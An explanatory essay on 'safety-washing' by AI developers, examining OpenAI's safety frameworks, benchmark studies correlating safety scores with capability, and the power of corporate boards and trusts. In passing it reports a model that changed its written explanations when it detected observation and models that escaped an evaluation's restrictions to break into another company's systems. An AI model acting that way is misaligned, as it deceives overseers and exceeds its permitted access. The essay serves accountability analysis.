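# Safety-washing by AI developers, and whether openness about risky conduct helps the public hold them to account

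## What safety-washing means and how it differs from honest failure

Safety-washing means presenting AI work, or an AI company, as safer or more responsible than the facts support, whether or not the company realises it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, filed to sell shares to the public and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The sale in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), to build more of that technology.

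Some people took the warning as candour and others as advertising. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term has no sharp boundary in ordinary use. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean cutting-edge AI, and what counts as cutting-edge changes with every release. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, and they described their own work as focused on safety from the start. A reputation for caution is worth money to a company like that, which gives it a reason to overstate its caution. Reporters, legislators, investors and employees therefore have reason to check its claims.

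### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist, coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to criticise hotels that put up cards asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. He concluded that the real aim was often profit, since washing fewer towels lowers a hotel's laundry costs. "Ethics washing" applied the idea to technology companies that paid lip service to principles of AI ethics but did not keep to them. A Forbes article, summarised in *Beware safety-washing* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2023), sorted the offenders into four groups: those who do it out of ignorance, those who start with good intentions and slip, those who spin the truth, and those who lie outright.

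*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, proposed a word for the same behaviour in AI safety. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. The writer had read, in a book unfriendly to Chevron, that the company spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The writer confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but cautioned that the claim about the money might still mislead. The writer also guessed that the towel cards do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up are sincere. So the word covered partly useful and partly sincere conduct from the beginning.

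The post's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer thought the project would probably do harm, but knew it only from the company's website and admitted there might be more to it.

The term "safety-washing" may be older than the 2022 post that gave it an influential definition. One commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. The post's writer replied that an earlier search of LessWrong and Google had turned up little, and the commenter guessed that most of those conversations had happened on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Nobody in the exchange produced a written example, so the evidence for earlier use is one person's memory.

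Vaintrob's post followed in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site. She had drafted it before she found the earlier one. For her, safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it is not. Those are two separate claims, and the second is the more common in corporate speech because it needs no test results. Vaintrob listed ways to do it:

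- choosing whichever idea of safety is convenient and concentrating on that;
- saying "safety" for other things that the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias;
- publicising a safety team without giving it much power;
- promoting the view that worries about AI safety are crazy.

She also said that safety-washing makes people lose track of what matters, work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, and feel safer than they should. It also weakens the company's incentive to improve safety, because a firm that already has the public's approval gains little from doing the expensive safety work that would justify it.

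The word has since widened to cover warnings of danger. In September 2026 a columnist applied it, in Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, to AI executives who describe the catastrophes their products might cause. The columnist argues that the public takes the warning as proof of responsibility while investors take it as proof of a powerful product, so confessing the danger becomes a licence to go on producing it. The argument draws on research on moral licensing, the finding that people who have just behaved well allow themselves more latitude afterwards. The columnist concedes that the research concerns individuals, that the size of the effect is disputed, and that the comparison with companies is only an analogy.

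The companies reject the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). A warning becomes safety-washing when it leads people to believe in precautions that the company does not take, not merely when it is good for business.

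Safety-washing is different from "AI washing", which Mondaq's *AI-washing Legal Risk* defines as exaggerated, misleading or unsupported claims about AI in marketing, product descriptions or reports to investors. For example, a firm adds a bought-in model to a minor part of an old product and calls the whole thing "AI-powered", or sells a service as autonomous while staff quietly do much of the work. Safety-washing exaggerates the care that goes into the technology rather than the technology itself, which may be as powerful as advertised.

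### Four kinds of misleading presentation

People use the one word for four kinds of conduct, and each calls for different evidence.

The simplest form of safety-washing is a false statement. Anyone alleging it has to produce a fact that contradicts what the company said. Eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, according to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), a commentary that relies on an Associated Press report. Neely notes that the legal theory depends on what OpenAI said about the product, not on whether the product is dangerous. The claims are still untested, so they illustrate this kind of accusation but don't yet prove it.

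A true statement can also mislead, usually because the speaker has left something out. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that in one internal test the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model does things its developer did not want, fell from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with Astra. Anyone who heard only that would conclude that Astra was much better behaved. But OpenAI also said that Astra had begun to recognise when researchers were watching it and had altered its written explanations to suit, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts. Good scores are harder to trust when a model behaves differently under observation. If OpenAI had published only the score, its statement would have been accurate but would have given the wrong impression. OpenAI published both, so this example is not a charge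 against the company.

A company may also make a promise sincerely and later drop it. Frontier developers make many of their promises in safety frameworks, published policies that say which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own framework, grades its own compliance and can revise the text at will, according to *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), published on the unsigned website The AI Downside. The companies also still do much of the testing in-house, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The AI Downside gives the example of OpenAI, which weakened its promise by adding a clause that allows it to lower its own standards if a rival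 releases first. The clause is public, so someone reading the policy for the first time can learn where OpenAI stands, but an employee who joined because of the earlier wording now has a weaker promise than the company once offered.

The last kind is a structure that looks stronger than it is. Vaintrob's safety team with plenty of press coverage and little power is a small example. A larger one may be Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects four of its seven directors. The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic disclosed these arrangements in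 the prospectus, so investors who read it can find them, but most people who heard only that the trust elects a majority of the board would assume it has the final say.

### Honest failure

A careful company can still build something that does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious safety failure, but it would count as safety-washing only if, before or after the incident, OpenAI had described its containment as more secure than its evidence warranted.

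A company fails honestly when its safety claim fits the evidence it has at the time, but that evidence later turns out to be wrong. It safety-washes when it claims more than its evidence supports, even if everyone involved believes the claim. A sincere overstatement deserves less blame than a lie, but it misleads investors and legislators just as much.

Safety claims need to be checked again over time, because a claim that was fair in January can be false by June. A company that abandons a commitment, says so plainly and explains why may have made a bad decision, but it has not hidden anything. It is hiding the change if it keeps taking credit for the old commitment.

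Motive is a poor test for safety-washing. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many views about AI safety in the industry are "very genuinely held". He also thinks that commercial considerations weigh heavily on companies that spend huge sums, have little protection against cheaper rivals and want money from public investors. The same executive can have both motives, and outsiders will mostly be guessing if they try to decide which one drove a particular speech. They can sometimes document the gap between the speech and the evidence.

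### The objection that nobody can measure safety

A commenter on Vaintrob's post made the main case against the term "safety-washing". The commenter argued that it is very hard to say objectively that an AI company is "doing it wrong", because nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, whereas anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or at how a farm treats its animals. The commenter feared that the term would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with the accuser about methods.

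Vaintrob had described using "safety" to mean unbiased, inoffensive models as a form of safety-washing. The commenter replied that a developer who wants harmless AI in the future has good reason to make it harmless now, and described a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works on nearer dangers instead. That researcher is making AI safer but could still be accused of safety-washing.

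The fear has some support. In the original LessWrong post, the writer's main complaint about the start-up was that it held a theory of safety the writer thought was wrong. Critics now also make the accusation for nearly opposite reasons. Vaintrob suspected companies of talking about bias to avoid the subject of extinction, while Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that companies talk about existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

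Measurement may also get harder. Developers already have their models write much of their code, and some expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. AI cannot yet do that, but Anthropic has told investors that models could pass flaws on to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anthropic also told them that its ability to measure how well its models' behaviour matches its intentions may decline.

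Vaintrob accepted much of the objection and said she did not want to hand people more bludgeons, but she doubted that the right approach to climate or humane food is as well understood as the commenter supposed. She also distinguished three developers who work on bias: one because it seems a step towards controlling AI, one because bias is bad, and one who finds safety hard and works on bias because it is something that can be done. She thought only the third was likely to confuse people. But the three differ in their reasons, which outsiders cannot see. The commenter preferred another of her suggestions, which was to say "existential safety" when that is what one means.

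A stronger reply draws on the complaint about Chevron's butterfly preserve, which compares what the company spent on the preserve with what it spent publicising it, and doesn't involve carbon. Much the same can be done with an AI developer, because its promises and the powers people hold over it can be checked even where safety has no agreed unit. Outsiders can ask whether the company ran the tests it promised before it released the model, who can dismiss the directors, and whether an outside evaluator can publish bad news without permission. On the last question, Anthropic has given staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and internal tools, and Neely reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, but Anthropic still decides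 what falls into those categories.

Some promises are easier to check than others. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders can see whether a release is delayed, but they have to take the company's word that it had enough confidence unless someone else gets to see the evidence.

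Vaintrob proposed an outside standard modeled on Certified Humane, a welfare label for animal products, though she expected companies to try to game it. A commenter who had studied the Fair Trade movement raised a similar concern, because the involvement of major companies there seemed to weaken existing standards and multiply feeble certificates. The commenter called this weak evidence and still thought AI companies should have some part in safety decisions.

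Comparing a developer's conduct with its promises can show that it claimed to do more than it did, but this proves less than accusers often want. A developer could keep every promise and still build a dangerous system, or break several without hurting anyone. The comparison also can't be made for a developer that promised nothing.

Even a well-documented gap changes little unless the company is accountable, meaning that it must explain its conduct to others who can impose consequences for it. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not answer questions about its prospectus, citing federal rules that restrict what it may say during a share sale, and the columnist had no power to compel an answer. Under the arrangement that Neely describes, METR can get answers and publish them, but a court, a regulator, or customers and investors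 willing to leave must impose the consequences.

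## Working out what a safety claim commits a developer to

A court or a customer can hold a company only to statements that rule something out. Developers often print such statements near others that rule out almost nothing. OpenAI put the sentence "We build for safety at every step" in the introductions of both its main safety policies. Ten pages later, one of those policies gives a rule for when OpenAI will not release a model.

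OpenAI wrote the two policies for different purposes. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own scheme for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the latter in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

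OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that when OpenAI announced this in August 2026, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, which largely dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the model Astra on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no replacement among its posts dated 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 version therefore seems to be still in force, though perhaps not for long.

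### Sorting the statements

Most statements about safety are values, intentions, promises or reported results. A value is something a company cares about. OpenAI's statement "We build for safety at every step" expresses a value, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute it. An intention is what a company hopes or plans to do. For example, OpenAI writes that it will keep researching nuclear and radiological threats, which would be false only if it gave up the subject. A promise is a commitment that someone could catch the company breaking, such as a rule against releasing a model in stated circumstances. A reported result is a claim about something that has already happened, usually a test.

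The borders are blurry, so it helps to put the same questions to every statement:

- What would make it false?
- Who decides whether that has happened?
- Can the company change it alone?
- What does breaking it cost the company?

A statement of values usually fails the first question, so there is little point in asking the others. Promises tend to pass the first question but fail the second or third.

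Qualifying words can turn a promise into an intention. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that it draws on the recommendations of outside experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could skip any of these steps on a given occasion without making the statement false. The hedges may be sensible, since nobody can foresee every model, but a reader should count as commitments only the parts they don't qualify.

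### Three clauses from OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented", and those measures must reduce the risk enough. To show that OpenAI had broken this rule, someone would have to show that it released a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI is fairly exact about the harms it means, which include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. But in the section on accepting risk, it does not say how probable such an incident would have to be for it to hold a model back.

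OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. It runs tests with cut-offs fixed in advance and then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion can favour caution, and OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it merely could not rule this out. Still, an outsider who disagreed about a particular model could only dispute OpenAI's judgement, not point to a broken rule. OpenAI also says it will update the document as its processes and legal duties change. The clause is stronger on the consequences of a breach. OpenAI has named this document as its framework under California law, so a breach could concern the state as well as affect the company's reputation.

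The Preparedness Framework has a similar rule. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter post about the April 2025 version, calls it clearly better than its predecessor. But the post objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This leaves whoever makes the decision to interpret "sufficiently" for themselves.

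That person is the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) collected the relevant clauses in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. On the last point, OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a required safety review between stages of development, but the advisory group still only "may" review the decisions.

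OpenAI can also change this rule on its own, and it has changed an earlier one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 OpenAI changed this to say it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken steps to reduce the danger. It made the change openly, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the framework a "living document".

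The same update added the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival's model. It looks like the weakest of the three, but its text is more restrictive than Fortune's summary, which said OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Under the text, which Coggins and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, keep them more protective than the rival's, share information to support that claim, and "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".

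That acknowledgement is easier to check than anything in the other two clauses. OpenAI would break it by lowering its safeguards for this reason without saying so, and recognizing the breach wouldn't require a theory of AI risk. But someone with inside knowledge would still have to reveal the change.

Judged by the same questions, Dario Amodei's pledge about pacing Anthropic's releases is closer to an intention than a promise, because only Anthropic can tell whether it has been broken.

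### The argument that the framework guarantees nothing

Coggins and colleagues went further than criticising particular clauses. They concluded that the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

The paper's method comes from affordance theory, which began in psychology and concerns the actions an object makes possible for particular people. A football makes a game possible only if someone finds the ball, knows how to play and lives among others who want to join in. In the paper's version of the theory, an object can demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action. People can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal.

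The researchers compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises for evaluation with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They then assigned one of the theory's verbs to each clause that gives duties or powers to the chief executive, the advisory group or the board's safety committee.

By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories, because OpenAI tests for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It requests some research in three more, allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands none. They also found that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI had already released its o1 model after rating it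 Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. Finally, they found that the chief executive may release even more dangerous models, since he can bypass the advisory group.

The finding about the chief executive is the best supported because it rests on OpenAI's own wording. The paper weakens it a little by adding that he co-leads the board committee that oversees him, a claim based on a 2024 OpenAI announcement that may have been out of date by the time the paper appeared.

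The count of categories is less damaging than it seems, because the repository includes environmental harm, unequal performance across groups and the welfare of AI systems, while OpenAI wrote the framework for sudden, severe harms. Coggins and colleagues themselves note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations, deception and several other problems outside the framework. OpenAI describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack". That reply is partly fair, but the framework gives no guidance on safeguards for risks it does not prioritise.

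"Encourages" is also a strong word for what OpenAI did about Medium capability. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because, it said, they had played no practical part in its work. Dropping them permits the release of such models without extra safeguards, but does not seem to encourage it.

The finding that nothing is guaranteed depends heavily on one premise, that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and so cannot force anyone to do anything. That is true, but it would be just as true if OpenAI had written that it would never release a High model under any circumstances and would let outsiders audit every decision. Such a policy would commit the company to far more than the present one does, yet by the same reasoning it would not demand anything either. The finding is therefore mostly about voluntary policies in general. The premise is reasonable support for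 the researchers' broader conclusion that the public cannot rely on developers to regulate themselves, but their clause-by-clause tables are more useful than their title for comparing one developer's policy with another's. They examined only this framework and left out its interaction with the law.

The main change since then has been in the law. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework is a partial answer. In it, OpenAI covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, counts much smaller disasters as severe, and records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. OpenAI also ties the document to legal duties, which weakens the objection that it is only a PDF.

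Much of the criticism still applies. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to deal with the problem by monitoring models after release. It also calls its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The company still decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

### Why cheap claims carry little information

A statement that fails all four questions gives us very little information about a company if careless companies make it too. It can still seem informative because we would expect a careful company to make it.

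Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 developers are careful and 700 are careless. Nearly all the careful ones, 95%, claim to put safety first. The claim is easy to make and customers like it, so 80% of the careless ones make it too. That gives 285 careful developers and 560 careless ones making the claim. Someone who knew nothing else about a developer should put its chance of being careful at 30% before hearing the claim and at only 34% afterward.

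Now suppose the claim is expensive for a company that does not live up to it, and only 10% of the careless developers make it.

| Claim | Careful developers who make it | Careless developers who make it | Chance that a claimant is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Costly | 285 | 70 | 80% |

The careful developers behave identically in both rows. All the extra information comes from the careless ones who keep quiet.

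Almost every developer makes the easy claim that it puts "safety first", because staying silent would make it look much less careful. On the same numbers, only 155 developers don't make the claim, and 15 of those are careful, so silence lowers the estimated chance that a developer is careful from 30% to about 10%. Making the claim barely raises that estimate.

A burdensome claim helps to identify careful developers only if the burden falls more heavily on careless ones. Suppose the claim required so much paperwork that only half of the careful developers made it. Then 150 careful and 70 careless developers would make the claim, and the chance that a developer making it is careful would fall from 80% to 68%. A penalty for breaking a promise works better than paperwork, because a company that means to keep its word expects never to face it. This is the reason to ask what a developer would lose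 by breaking a statement.

OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company with no interest in safety would be unlikely to spend that much, so the spending is fairly good evidence that OpenAI cares about safety. But a company could announce such a figure without spending the money, so the announcement is stronger evidence once someone outside OpenAI can confirm the spending.

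Admissions can also burden the developer that makes them. When OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the model then needed stronger safeguards. A company that cared only about selling the model would have had a motive to find that it fell just short of that level. But the admission also benefits OpenAI by advertising how powerful the model is.

### Reported results

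An accurate test score can still mislead people about the reason for an improvement, even though it looks firmer than a promise because it describes something that has already happened. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues investigated one way accurate scores can mislead in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with the 2022 LessWrong post.

The researchers studied safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models on qualities such as honesty or resistance to misuse. If a benchmark mostly reflects how capable a model is, a company can train a bigger model, watch the safety score rise and announce progress on safety. The researchers wanted to know which benchmarks allow this. They thought argument couldn't settle the question because there are plausible arguments on both sides, so they took measurements instead.

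The researchers first arranged the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks covered areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more because its scores were more spread out.

Then they extracted the grid's first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and this combination captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. A model's capability score is its position along this component. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, for instance, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

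Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, flipping the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores, which depends only on the order of the models and not on the size of the scores. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are largely unrelated.

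Here is the calculation for five invented models. Their capability ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their safety ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so the two orders differ only in that the third and fourth models have swapped places. The differences in rank, $d$, are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With $n = 5$ models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

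Anyone who knew how capable these five models were could have predicted their safety ranking almost perfectly without running the safety test.

Ren and colleagues found correlations nearly that high for several well-known benchmarks, and strongly negative ones for others:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.888 |
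| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in supervision research) | 0.777 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.285 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.314 |
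| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. They got similar results when they replaced the capability score with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. MT-Bench scores correlated with training compute at 0.798.

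A company that reports a higher ETHICS score may therefore have done little more than build a bigger model. Size alone is unlikely to explain a developer's improvement on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, because larger models tended to know more that could help with weapons and to flatter their users more.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Across the chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another, root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.201. They differ because the Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The Brier score can fairly compare two calibration methods on the same model,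 but across different models it mostly reflects accuracy. A developer could therefore choose the more flattering measure without saying anything false.

The paper names one developer, Google DeepMind, for how it reported results on BBQ, a test of social bias. Questions in BBQ's ambiguous half do not contain enough information to settle the answer, while those in its disambiguated half do. The test's creators included the disambiguated half for comparison, and scores on it correlated with capability at 0.768. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported higher scores on that half as a safety result. They call this a mistake and do not accuse the company of intending to mislead.

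A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for the people who use it, even if it improved only because it got larger. But the correlation undermines the developer's claim to credit, because the improvement would probably have come anyway. A sceptical reader can ask whether the model does better than one of similar general ability that did not get the safety treatment. If it does, the developer can claim credit for the difference.

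A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a badly designed test may be unrelated to both capability and safety. But they go too far in concluding that alignment theory, in which theorists derive research problems from imagined dangers, is counterproductive for guiding safety research. Their results show that tests such as MT-Bench do not isolate what the theorists worry about. This is a flaw in the tests, and the theorists could reasonably ask for better ones.

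The figures are dated. They come from models of the Llama 3 generation and earlier, which ranged from tiny to large. The correlations may be weaker among frontier models, which are much closer in ability, so 0.812 is not a reliable figure for TruthfulQA in 2026. The method is easy to repeat on newer models, and the researchers recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

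*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) names the 2024 paper as its closest methodological model but does not rerun its correlations. Gringras and Salahshoor screened 112,303 academic records, found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and checked how well the claims matched the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this reasoning mode was on or off. They estimate that about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models.

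The percentages describe academic papers, so they don't show how often developers leave out the same details. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the tests, and they stress that a poorly documented result may still be correct. But a developer's claim that "the model could not carry out the attack" is far less reassuring if the developer tested an older version or switched off the reasoning mode and tools that customers will have. Outsiders who know the version, date and settings can repeat a test on any model they can use. If the developer tested a version it never released, only people it gives access to can check the result.

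## Checking whether a board or trust can stop the company

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the company's promise to hold back a dangerous model is only as strong as the people who can overrule him. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation for this purpose and Anthropic has a trust. Six questions help to establish how much power such a body really has:

- Who appoints and removes its members?
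- What can it veto?
- What information must the company give it?
- Who can overrule or abolish it?
- Who can go to court to enforce its purpose?
- Has it ever blocked anything?

If a board or trust has never blocked anything, outsiders can't tell whether it is useless or whether managers avoid fights they expect to lose. OpenAI's board is especially informative because it did act, dismissing the chief executive in November 2023. He was back within five days.

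### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and so is OpenAI's main business. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must balance the public purpose with the interests of shareholders and of people the company's conduct affects.

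In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to hold a public benefit corporation to its purpose. Together they must own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. Directors owe no duty to other people just because those people have an interest in the public purpose. Someone harmed by an AI model could still sue over the harm, and a state could sue over a deceptive advertisement, but neither could sue over the directors' neglect of the public purpose.

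Going public made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to qualify. The company is worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, so a private shareholder would have needed about $22 billion of stock to reach 2%. An investor in the listed company needs only about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price of $83. A pension fund or a group of worried small investors could easily hold that many.

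Winning would be harder, because the directors' decision stands if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and struck a balance that a sensible person could approve. If a board studied a model's risks, argued about them and released the model anyway, its decision would probably stand.

The law allows directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be, so the legal form is more useful to directors who already want to be careful. If they give up revenue for safety and shareholders complain, they can point to the public purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

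OpenAI's business has the same status as Anthropic and also has a nonprofit foundation above it, so Axios seems wrong to have called Anthropic's status a "bigger deal" than the foundation. The foundation is also a charity, so a state attorney general can take it to court for abandoning its purpose.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. The board would also decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover such systems.

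However, the directors depended on management for information. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, answered by citing an outside review that the new board had commissioned.

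On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no detail. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chair of the board and resigned from the company. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it.

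The employees had money at stake because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may also have admired Altman or resented the lack of an explanation. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. No court reversed the decision, and no shareholder could vote it down. OpenAI's legal documents gave employees and Microsoft no say either, but together they overturned it. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it.

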